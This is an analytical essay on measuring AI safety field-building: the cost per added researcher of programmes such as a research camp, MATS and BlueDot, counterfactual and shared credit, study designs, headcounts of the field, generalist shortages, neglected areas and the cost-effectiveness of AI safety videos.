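The assessment's headline range of $12,000–30,000 uses the two middle figures. For comparison, Holton and Yagudin found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals for "upskilling" cost $53,000 per person per year. Even when they assumed that every such grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the camp looked cheaper.

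With the small budget, the camp costs less than $53,000 per person converted if it converts at least 1.1% of its participants, so even the pessimistic estimate of 1.6% is enough. With the large budget, it has to convert 5.7%, which is near the bottom of Holton's range. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the grants, because a grant pays for a year of full-time study, and someone who leaves the camp wanting to do research may still need one.

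The camp paid Arb $10,000 for the work. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and the assessment names Leech as a typical researcher the camp produced. The camp's organisers could comment before publication. But Holton investigated independently. He says he had expected almost everyone to be on a path into AI safety already, and the clear exceptions surprised him. The conflict of interest seems less serious than the lack of a comparison group, because an assessor with no ties to the camp would still have had to guess what those eight people would otherwise have done.

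### Whether the camp and MATS are rivals

Holton and Yagudin wanted to compare the camp with MATS, but found no estimate of how many researchers MATS had added. Kidd replied in the comments that this was the wrong measure for MATS, which mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. He said that some of the camp's alumni later join MATS, and suggested judging each programme by how well it performs its own stage of this pipeline. Holton agreed that the two are complements, so their costs per researcher can't be compared directly.

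One of the camp's organisers agreed that they aren't rivals but rejected the idea of a pipeline, because people don't go through it in order. For example, someone led a research project at the camp one year and joined another project as a participant the next. The camp is also online and part-time, which suits people who have a job and want to try research on the side.

If the two were rivals, a donor should fund whichever adds researchers more cheaply. If they are complements, the donor should find out where people are getting stuck, because more camp alumni may be worth little when the next programme has no room for them. Kidd thought the tightest limit was mentorship, not money.

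### Converting the camp's result into research years

A commenter asked how the camp would compare with the programmes in the Center for AI Safety's model, which measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Holton assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces 10 QARYs:

10 QARYs / $30,000 ≈ 333 QARYs per $1 million.

Holton's figure is more than 17 times the model's result for ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for undergraduates, which the published table lists as 19. He thought the two were similar, but he may have read the wrong row, because his figure is close to the 340 for undergraduate stipends.

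Another commenter pointed out that 10 QARYs is impossible at the model's discount rate of 20% a year, and that the model values engineers at a tenth of a scientist. Holton then counted ten years of research as 4.5, and assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists and the rest contribute nothing:

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million.

He added that a three-year delay before they start would halve this to about 38. At the pessimistic cost of $60,000 per researcher, the figure would be 19, the same as for the summer course.

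Even the corrected figure isn't comparable with the others in the table. Holton counted a year of research as one QARY, which implies a topic about as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, while the model's baseline scientist works on a topic ten times as relevant. If the camp's alumni also worked on topics that relevant, the camp's figure would rise from 38 to 380, moving it from near the bottom of the table to just above the stipends.

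### What MATS and BlueDot report

MATS publishes the best-known job figures. In its call for applications to its ninth round, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave about the same percentages for its alumni, without a graduation cutoff. The cutoff matters because recent graduates have had less time to find a job.

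The result also depends on what counts as working in AI safety. MATS followed up 36 people who had stayed on for an extension of its spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so the share working in the field is 61% or 83%, depending on whether the second group counts. About a third of the 36 were doing independent research, which an evaluator might not count as a job in the field.

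A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 responses, from a little over a quarter of everyone who had taken part. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The published employment table also looks wrong, because it lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent round at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company.

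Other fellowships may do worse than MATS. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, notes that MATS is prestigious and may be better at placing people, and expects short or remote programmes to have lower rates. Chris Clay collected over 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and also found a figure of around 80%, but both Żurek and Clay advise caution about it.

BlueDot's figures are harder to reconcile. 80,000 Hours reports nearly 1,000 people in full-time AI safety roles out of just over 7,000 participants, which is about 14%. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course", but doesn't define an impactful role. Both figures could be right if many participants don't finish, or if the 25% includes jobs in other fields such as biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. BlueDot Impact's *About us* page gives a newer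 total of over 10,000 people trained, but its *Technical AI Safety* page gives the number now working to make AI go well only as "100s".

According to its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, BlueDot Impact judges its courses by proxies such as the number of accepted participants, partly because results arrive so late.

80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people already in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This is good evidence that these projects reach people who later work in AI safety and that those people value them. It doesn't show how many would have stayed out of the field without them. Someone may call a course important because it convinced them to change career, or because they met their first employer there a year after deciding to change.

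### The hundred careers credited to BlueDot

80,000 Hours' figure of nearly 100 careers assumes that BlueDot made its working alumni around 10% more likely to join the field. It is easier to see what this means if you include the participants who didn't join:

careers added = participants × (share who joined − share who would have joined anyway).

The first share is 1,000 out of 7,000, or 14.3%. Nobody knows the second.

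| Share who would have joined anyway | People who would have joined anyway | Careers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.3% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 12.9% | 900 | 100 |
| 10% | 700 | 300 |
| 5% | 350 | 650 |

80,000 Hours' estimate therefore implies that 12.9% of participants would have gone into AI safety without BlueDot. This may understate the courses' effect. If "10% more likely" meant 10 percentage points, so that the courses raised each participant's chance from 4.3% to 14.3%, BlueDot would have added 700 careers.

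A fairly small study could show whether BlueDot's effect is large, but an effect as small as the one 80,000 Hours supposed would be hard to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 14.3%, a study would need about 150 people in each of two groups. Detecting the difference between 12.9% and 14.3% would require about 9,000 in each group, which is more than had taken the courses.

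The table also leaves out people who joined sooner because of a course. Suppose BlueDot got 900 people into the field six months earlier than they would have joined anyway. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year, those six months are worth 1 − 0.8^0.5 ≈ 11% of a career, so the 900 add up to about 95 careers. That would nearly double BlueDot's credit. Without discounting, six months is 1/60 of a 30-year career, and the 900 add up to only 15 careers. A programme that claims to speed people up, as MATS does, should record both whether and when its alumni got their first job in the field.

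### Shared credit and displaced candidates

One commenter on the camp's assessment had left a job to spend four months learning and working on a camp project. They took the AI Safety Fundamentals course at the same time, then attended two rounds of MATS and received funding for independent research. The camp, the course, MATS and the funder could each count this person as a success.

BlueDot's nearly 1,000 alumni and 80% of MATS's 446 fellows add up to over 1,300 people, but McAleese estimated the whole field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. That estimate may have been too low, and the definitions differ, but many people probably appear on more than one list.

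Asking each programme for its counterfactual impact doesn't fix the problem. If someone needed both the camp and MATS to become a researcher, the career counts twice, as with the student group and the stipend. If either one would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so the claims add up to zero. Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages what each programme contributes when it is added, across every possible order of adding them. In both cases, the camp and MATS get half a career each.

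Shapley values are a fair way to share credit but a poor guide to funding. They are the same in both cases, yet closing the camp would mean one fewer researcher in one case and no change in the other. To tell the cases apart, a donor deciding whether to close the camp needs to know whether people who missed it found another way into the field.

A new hire may also take a job that someone else would have done. Thomas-Walters points out that placing someone adds to the field only if they wouldn't have entered it otherwise and the employer wouldn't have filled the job with someone equally good. If half of the 100 careers credited to BlueDot were in jobs with an equally good runner-up, the gain would fall to about 50 careers, plus whatever the runners-up went on to do in AI safety.

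The risk of displacing another candidate is greatest where many similar people compete for the same job. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, while organisations struggle to find senior staff. A programme that places a head of operations in a job that had been empty for months displaces nobody, and someone who founds an organisation creates jobs for others.

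When respondents to the MATS alumni survey described how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what a person can contribute in any job, but a CV, a contact or a reference mostly affects who gets hired. These can still be useful if they help an employer choose the better candidate or persuade a cautious one to hire at all.

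Surveys of participants can't measure displacement, because participants rarely know who would have been chosen in their place. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to measuring it. It recorded 15 headhunting placements in which an employer hired someone the employer hadn't otherwise been considering. But even these records don't show how good the employers' other candidates were.

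### Lotteries, cut-offs and rejected applicants

Education researchers have faced the same problem, because good schools attract good students. In *Breaking Ties*, Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Narita used the lotteries and admission cut-offs of New York City's schools to separate the effect of a school from the quality of its intake. Schools with a grade A on the city's report cards raised mathematics scores and graduation rates, but by less than an ordinary statistical comparison suggested. They called the bias in the ordinary comparison "egregious" for schools that select their students. AI safety fellowships are highly selective, so their placement figures may overstate their effect for the same reason.

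A lottery among borderline applicants would provide the best evidence. A fellowship with 120 places could admit its 90 strongest applicants and draw the other 30 at random from the next 60. On average, the 30 winners and 30 losers would differ only in whether they took part. With groups this small, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, so the fellowship would have to repeat the lottery or pool results with other programmes. Four rounds would reduce the margin to about 13 points.

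A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit proposed randomising one MATS round among its best applicants. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years until AGI, and that giving the best mentors even slightly weaker fellows could do a lot of damage. This is a decent argument against drawing lots for every place, but a much weaker one against a lottery among applicants near the bar, whom selectors can barely tell apart. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. These results cover only people MATS admitted, so they don't show that its selection is useless, but they suggest that the order of candidates near the bar is mostly noise.

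A programme that won't admit people by lottery can compare applicants just above its admission cut-off with those just below, an approach called a regression discontinuity design. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) did this for all 35 public universities in Texas and found that the typical student who barely got in became 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree. Thomas-Walters suggests using the design on past applicants to AI safety programmes, with full-time work in the field 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome. Evaluators could find much of this information on LinkedIn without surveying anyone, though programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using application data in this way.

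The cut-off has to affect who takes part. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 round, and on the empirical track roughly the 600 with the highest scores went through to mentors. Scoring just above that line rather than just below it made little difference to an applicant's chance of a fellowship, because mentors hardly ever chose people near the bottom of the 600. It would be better to compare the last of the roughly 120 people who got offers with the first of the 63 or so on the waiting list.

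Rejected applicants also try again. About 26% of applicants to that round had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in attendance. Suppose that 60% of people just above the cut-off end up in AI safety, compared with 50% just below it, and that 95% of the first group took part at some point, compared with 25% of the second. The estimated effect of taking part is then

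(60% − 50%) / (95% − 25%) ≈ 14 percentage points.

The cheapest option is to track rejected applicants. One commenter suggested paying them $50 each to fill in a survey. Comparing them with participants usually makes a programme look better than it is, because the people it accepted were stronger to begin with, but a small gap between the two groups would still be informative. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* describes how BlueDot looked up a few rejected applicants and decided from what they were doing that it probably should have accepted them. BlueDot took this as a sign of mistakes in selection, but it is also a hint that some promising people do well without the course. BlueDot could find out how many by looking up a few hundred rejected applicants.

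No published study of an AI safety programme appears to use any of these three designs. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results, so better comparisons may exist in private. The closest published example that Thomas-Walters found is from effective altruism. In 2024, Fodor and Tidmarsh compared people who had attended EAGx conferences with people who hadn't. The conferences had an admissions process, but the study didn't use it to form the groups.

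Lotteries and cut-offs measure a fellowship's effect on borderline applicants, which may differ from its effect on the strongest ones. Studying borderline applicants suits a donor who is considering paying for 30 more places, but not one who is deciding whether the fellowship should exist at all, because a few exceptional fellows may account for most of its value. Neither design measures displacement, but employers could help by recording their runner-up whenever they hire a fellowship graduate, so that an evaluator can check a year later what the runner-up is doing.

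## Counting people, vacancies and gaps

Following alumni can show what one programme achieved, but not which kind of programme the field is missing. To find that out, movement builders often count the people doing each kind of work, estimate how many are needed, and prioritise the largest shortfalls. Even the counts differ a lot, although counting people should be easier than estimating how many are needed.

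### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical staff work at 67 active organisations and the non-technical staff at 49. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at its staff numbers.

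80,000 Hours reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, which it describes as growth of 3,000%. It took the 2025 figure from McAleese, so the two sources aren't independent. The starting point is also uncertain. One reader noticed that McAleese's new data shows over 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2022 version showed fewer than 50. McAleese accepts that his early figures are too high. He assumed that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so the 30 safety researchers he attributes to Google DeepMind are counted from 2010 onwards.

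This assumption also leaves out any growth within organisations, so the 21% annual growth he calculated for technical staff is probably too low. His totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 40% a year, which is probably too high because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

The counts differ most for AI companies. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Parmy Olson's Mint column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports much higher figures from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and found 373 full-time safety staff, including 119 at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees at these three companies and xAI.

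Much of the difference comes from definitions. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure or prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, while McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that even Glass.ai's figures were too low, but declined to provide their own. Using Glass.ai's figure for the companies would raise McAleese's total from 1,100 to about 1,370.

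McAleese sorts people by organisation, not by job, so neither count shows how many researchers, managers or organisers the field has. His technical total includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mostly train and house researchers. The policy researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI count as non-technical. You therefore can't use the split between 600 technical and 500 non-technical people to work out whether the field has too few people in operations.

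### Two thousand research fellows and three hundred others

In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, Constellation and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, counted training places instead. They estimate that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven other programmes will train around 300, including journalists, founders, policy staff and student organisers. They argue that the field now has a greater shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and heads of operations, than of researchers. For example, one policy fellowship drew thousands of applicants, but the job of helping to run it drew only a few qualified ones.

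The ratio of seven or eight to one is approximate. Kairos and Constellation extrapolated part of it from data that ends in late 2024. They also included some policy fellowships on the research side and counted places rather than people. They say a researcher typically goes through several programmes in turn, so one person can fill two or three of the 2,000 places in a few years. The figure of 300 also overstates the number of future generalists, because it includes the Pathfinder Fellowship for student organisers, most of whom still plan to become researchers.

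Even so, the research programmes have 2,000 places, far more than the field has new research jobs. If the field's 600 technical staff grow by 25% a year, that adds about 150 jobs, plus any that people leave. If McAleese missed half of the technical staff, growth adds about 300 jobs, and most of the places still can't lead to a new technical job in the field.

This doesn't yet show that the field trains too few generalists. An operations manager can learn the job at almost any company, whereas hardly anyone outside AI safety trains people to study deceptive AI. So the field's own programmes would probably lean towards research even if it had the right number of generalists and researchers.

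A newcomer made a different argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, after a selective pre-university programme and six months of unsuccessful fellowship applications. Because research fellowships are the main way to become known in the field, they also filter the people who later go into management and advocacy. Someone who is better than 94% of people at research and 99% at advocacy may be rejected for a fellowship, and the advocacy job then goes to someone whose main talent is research.

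The newcomer imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a MATS graduate who had risen to research manager, and a technology company manager with an MBA. The newcomer expected employers to choose the MATS graduate because MATS makes a person look more committed. An experienced hiring manager said they would make the same choice, but because they could teach a researcher to manage people, and had done so, whereas they couldn't give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. This is a good reason to promote researchers to lead research teams, but a much weaker reason to have them run finance or events.

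The newcomer also found that the few fellowships for non-researchers were the hardest to get into, with none accepting more than 2% of applicants. This suggests that many people want to do this work.

### How a job with hundreds of applicants stays empty

Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. They use "qualified" to mean committed to the mission, fairly knowledgeable about AI safety and generally competent.

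Few people meet all three requirements. Suppose that 300 people apply, and that 20% are committed, 10% know the field and 20% have the skills. If these qualities are unrelated, the employer can expect

300 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2 qualified applicants.

80,000 Hours says the strongest candidates tend to receive several offers, so an organisation's top choice may well go elsewhere. If five organisations advertise similar jobs and would all hire only the same two people, at least three jobs stay empty. Adding up the applicants for all five jobs would make the pool look far bigger than it is, because many people apply for all of them.

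*AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 investigation of the generalist shortage, found another reason to distrust the number of applicants. It draws on seven interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations, one of them a follow-up with someone already interviewed, and one written answer. AI writing tools have made applying so easy that a large number of applications no longer indicates much interest, and a well-written application no longer shows that the applicant thinks clearly. Employers mostly rely on personal connections instead, as MATS also found.

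The severity of the shortage also depends on which requirements employers insist on. In the example above, an employer willing to teach a new hire about AI safety would have 12 qualified applicants instead of 1.2. Kairos and Constellation accept this for finance, legal and personnel work, but think programme managers need their own understanding of the field to spot good opportunities. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a senior professional could learn enough in weeks. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and that person soon made it much more efficient.

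A reader who used to run a small national AI safety organisation doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of mentoring. People in AI safety have very different worldviews, and the reader had once mistakenly thought that a few bullet points captured them. The reader added that an organisation can't easily promote someone who doesn't understand its strategy.

No one has tested this systematically, though it wouldn't be hard. A funder could pay ten organisations to hire one experienced outsider each, then ask their managers after six months which mistakes came from not knowing the field. If there were few such mistakes, employers could fill many of these vacancies by changing their job adverts, and the field would need fewer new training programmes.

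Some of the missing people may also be working in other movements. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that effective altruism's community organisers are almost the only pool of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, Żurek replied that others exist but are hard to find, since they don't share a job title or a community that a recruiter could search. Another reader disagreed, arguing that environmental, labour and religious movements have tens of thousands of organisers, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. A good headhunter might therefore do more to fill the gap than another course would.

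### Who reports the shortage, and how to check it

Kairos and Constellation used the same post to announce the Generator Residency, their own three-month programme for generalists. Its first round brought 27 people to Berkeley, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Kairos has since raised $50 million to expand its work on talent. You'd expect people who find a gap to try to fill it, so this doesn't discredit the claim. But outsiders can't check their evidence, which consists of conversations with about 30 senior leaders and recent hiring rounds at organisations they don't name.

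*AI safety is maturing* is a partly independent check, since its authors didn't know about the April post until they were finishing their own. They aren't neutral, because they are generalists trying to enter the field and began with the idea of starting a fellowship, but they say so and asked readers for contrary evidence. Most of their interviewees came from fieldbuilding and governance organisations, so they learned little about technical ones.

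Interviewees described a shortage that varied by organisation and seniority. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the roles they fill in a year are close to operations. The leader of a small research organisation, by contrast, said hiring generalists wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had filled its last operations vacancy. Interviewees were mostly short of senior professionals who know how businesses and governments work, and there might be no shortage of motivated beginners.

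This matters because Kairos and Constellation propose to train ambitious junior people. A three-month residency can teach a 23-year-old to run a workshop, but it can't give them ten years of management experience. Two of the first residents have begun to address this with Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.

Salaries could provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. When employers badly need a kind of worker, they should offer more money. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that the median technical role still pays more than the median fieldbuilding role. Employers may value generalists less than they claim, or they may have to pay researchers more because AI companies compete for them. Trends in pay would be more informative than levels. If pay for heads of operations were rising faster than pay for researchers, that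 would be good evidence of a shortage. A reader of *AI safety is maturing* similarly suggested looking at how much organisations spend on each type of role.

### What the talent review couldn't find out

In late April 2026, Żurek collected all the posts and documents she could find on hiring and training in AI safety from about the previous three years. She also interviewed five senior operations professionals. The table lists the main shortages described in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* and what Żurek could not establish about each kind of work.

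| Kind of work | Reported shortage | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers | How many graduates of most fellowships stay in the field |
| Information security | Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board require it, and very few programmes teach it | How AI's growing hacking ability will change demand |
| Policy and governance | People who understand both technology and policy; experienced political operators | Almost everything about current hiring needs |
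| Operations and fieldbuilding | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | How large the shortage is, since much of the evidence is anecdotal or unpublished |
| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide | Hiring needs at foundations other than Coefficient Giving |
| Leadership | A few organisations have searched for a leader for a long time | Whether the field has enough leaders and founders |

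Żurek is least certain about policy. The most thorough public account she found of what policy employers want dates from 2023. She counted 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, which probably produce several hundred graduates a year. Most receive plenty of applications, but at least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for. Żurek thinks applicants may have failed to meet basic requirements and selectors may also have been too strict. She warns that fellowships probably lose many promising people by being too strict.

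She found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, although Kidd and others have argued that it does. She guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of these achieve much. Incubators could help by publishing whether they struggle to find good founders, but she knows of none that do.

Vacancy counts wouldn't settle this question, because nobody advertises for people to found new organisations. They can also miss a shortage of leaders. When a director leaves and no replacement can be found, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. The vacancy is then filled, but the organisation has one fewer researcher and may have a mediocre director.

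The review also relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. Its section on grantmaking draws mostly on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, and the rest mostly on Kidd and MATS. Żurek warns readers about this reliance and about having been in the field for only four months.

Employers could fill many of these gaps by publishing, after each hiring round, how many people applied, how many met the requirements, how long the job stayed open and whether they hired an outsider. Completing a shared form would take perhaps an hour per hire. Within a year, the results would show whether the figure of zero to five qualified applicants is typical.

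### The search for neglected areas

An analyst can look for useful work that hardly anyone is doing, instead of counting vacancies. Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to do this for AI safety and governance. His report covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, and its main finding is that policy advocacy and communication are neglected. Researchers write many proposals, but few people turn them into draft laws or explain them to officials.

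Dickens had three months, so he first narrowed the 34 areas by judgement, without scoring them on a common scale, to two topics: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He set technical research aside mainly because it receives more money and because other people were better placed to find its neglected parts. He preferred advocacy to policy research partly because he thinks transformative AI may arrive before a long research programme produces useful results.

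Within the two topics, he listed possible projects, who was already working on them, and arguments for and against each. He then picked four:

- talking to policymakers about existential risk;
- writing legislation;
- persuading AI companies to train models to give weight to animal welfare;
- developing plans for how animals could fare well after transformative AI.

The neglect of advocacy was largely a reason for choosing the report's topic, and the report doesn't compare it with the neglect of the alternatives. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, says that work on implementing safety ideas gets less than 10% as much funding as research, but attributes this figure to "quick estimates". Dickens also has no background in policy, and says he spent only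 an hour on some topics that could have filled a PhD.

His evidence is better for particular tasks. He found seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk, some with at most one full-time person on this work. He found only three that write legislation, one of them mostly defunct. Someone who had worked on such bills told him that few people do this and that there should be more.

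McAleese's data roughly supports the claim that advocates are few. The organisations he labels "advocacy" have 79 full-time equivalents, about 7% of the field, while the non-technical organisations he labels "research" have 161, or about two for every advocate. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three governance researchers per advocate. McAleese's labels are crude, since he lists Encode under governance although it campaigns for laws.

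### Whether a gap should be a priority

Having few people in an area raises the value of the next one only if the work itself is worth doing. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each doubling of the people in an area brings the same benefit. The next person then adds roughly

k / N,

where N is the number of people already there and k measures how important and tractable the work is. With 604 technical staff and 79 advocates, the next advocate adds 604 / 79 ≈ 7.6 times as much as the next technical researcher if k is the same for both. If k is ten times lower for advocacy, the next advocate adds only about three quarters as much. If advocacy does harm on balance, as Leicht expects of a funded mass movement, the field is lucky to have so few advocates.

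Dickens reasons similarly about animals. He supposes that even an AI aligned with human values has a 20% chance of being bad for them. Because this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, he concludes that the next dollar probably does more good there. Rethink Priorities' summary puts the figure below 5%, which would make the next dollar at least 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 times as valuable. But this assumes that money is equally effective in both areas and that a bad outcome for animals matters as much as the catastrophes AI safety tries to prevent. If a dollar achieves only a quarter as much for animals, the advantage could disappear.

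The reason so few people do the work therefore matters. If people avoid it because it has less prestige than research, the gap is probably a real opportunity. If informed people have considered it and decided against it, their reasons are worth hearing before treating the gap as an opportunity. Dickens admits that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default. He doesn't understand why they think so, and says he may be missing something. Interviewing a few of them might have improved his report more than listing more organisations.

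Vacancies have a different weakness, because a job appears on a job board only after someone has agreed to pay for it. Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and says it doesn't fund some broad groups of projects. The field may badly need people for those projects, but there will be few vacancies. This is partly why the two methods found different gaps. Kairos and Constellation looked at jobs that organisations were trying to fill, so they found a shortage of generalists. Dickens looked for tasks that few organisations work on, and found that hardly anyone writes legislation.

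Funders can also create a shortage by spending more. If a foundation funds 20 new research manager positions in one month, 20 vacancies appear and research managers look scarce. The vacancies show how many managers the foundation wanted, but not whether the twentieth would reduce risk more than a lawyer drafting a bill.

Finally, a gap may close before new trainees arrive. Longview Philanthropy, a foundation, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in the same time. Programmes for generalists have multiplied too. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two that came out of the Generator Residency: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course for technical people moving into policy.

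If several groups respond to the same shortage without talking to one another, they can easily train too many people. If 100 generalist jobs are vacant and five programmes each train 40 people, there will be 200 candidates for 100 jobs, even though each programme is well below the size of the gap. The programmes could avoid this by telling each other how many people they plan to admit.

Security is an example of how hard it is to plan further ahead. Experts asked for more security specialists in 2023, and AI companies still advertise for them. But Żurek thinks the value of new security programmes depends on how systems like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, change the profession. They could take over much of the work, or lead to so many new attacks that companies need more defenders. A three-month programme for people with security experience can be adjusted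 to either outcome, but planning a two-year degree that starts in 2027 requires predicting what jobs will exist in 2029.

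## Measuring public outreach

Dickens found that communication about AI risk is neglected, but whether the next video or campaign is worth funding depends on what its audience does afterwards. This is harder to track for a video that might reach four million strangers than for a fellowship that can look up its 100 graduates a year later. Nearly all of the video's viewers will do nothing, a few may change career or write to a politician, and its maker will rarely find out who those few were.

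lucia, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spelled out the steps between a donation and a safer world. The money pays for a video, people watch it, some of them change their minds, some of those people act, and the risk falls. Video makers have good data on watching, and researchers can test whether people change their minds. There is very little evidence about anything after that.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

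Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared about ten channels and podcasts. They wanted a common unit for AI safety like the ones global health charities use, and started with video because the data was easiest to get. Their formula is

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and most audiences get between 1 and 10.
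- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1. If you'd give up four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video gets 0.25.
- Qm is how closely the message matches the one you most want to spread, from −1 to 1. Someone who wants viewers to change career, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give the second message 0.5.

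They then divided the result by the net cost, which was spending plus unpaid work at a market wage, minus income from adverts and sponsors. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes (2.5 to 5 hours) per dollar.

For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes of a person's time at the average world income, or 8 minutes of promoted video on YouTube. A Super Bowl advert also came to about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after tripling the figure to account for its mostly American audience. The channels look far better, but much of the gap comes from the quality weights, as the figure for Miles shows.

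Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's channel, and put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12, and his videos set the standard for Qf. With full marks for the message as well, the result is

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles replied that his channel's watch time was actually 46.4 million minutes, and that he had also appeared in many videos on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. He said he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up. The table keeps the weight of 12 and changes only the minutes and the cost.

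| Assumption | Minutes watched | Cost | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 379 |
| Real watch time of his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 557 |
| Adding Computerphile videos, except his earliest | 121.2 million | $1 million | 1,455 |
| Adding all his AI videos on Computerphile, counting only grants | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 5,747 |

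The last figure is 15 times the first. It is too favourable, because it counts Computerphile's viewers but not what Computerphile spent on filming. Better record-keeping could resolve most of this, but the weights are a more serious problem.

### What the weights and the minutes hide

Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched, and says every one of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. These answers persuaded Abramovitch to rate Miles's audience so highly. However, Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, objected that Miles was for years almost the only person making them, so people already in the field would naturally name him.

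Trazzi also disputed the score for his own TikTok clips. After he corrected a tenfold error, the estimate was about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave the clips an overall quality of 0.1, which makes 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, fewer than the Super Bowl. Trazzi first proposed a quality of 2, then lowered it to 1 after another commenter said his fidelity score was far too high. A quality of 1 would make the clips as cost-effective as the good YouTube channels. Abramovitch and Chen sensibly encourage readers to enter their own weights in the spreadsheet.

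For very influential viewers, the weights can matter far more than every other factor. Abramovitch and Chen suggest that Qa might be as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president. At that weight, one minute of the president's attention would be worth more than twice their entire original estimate for Miles.

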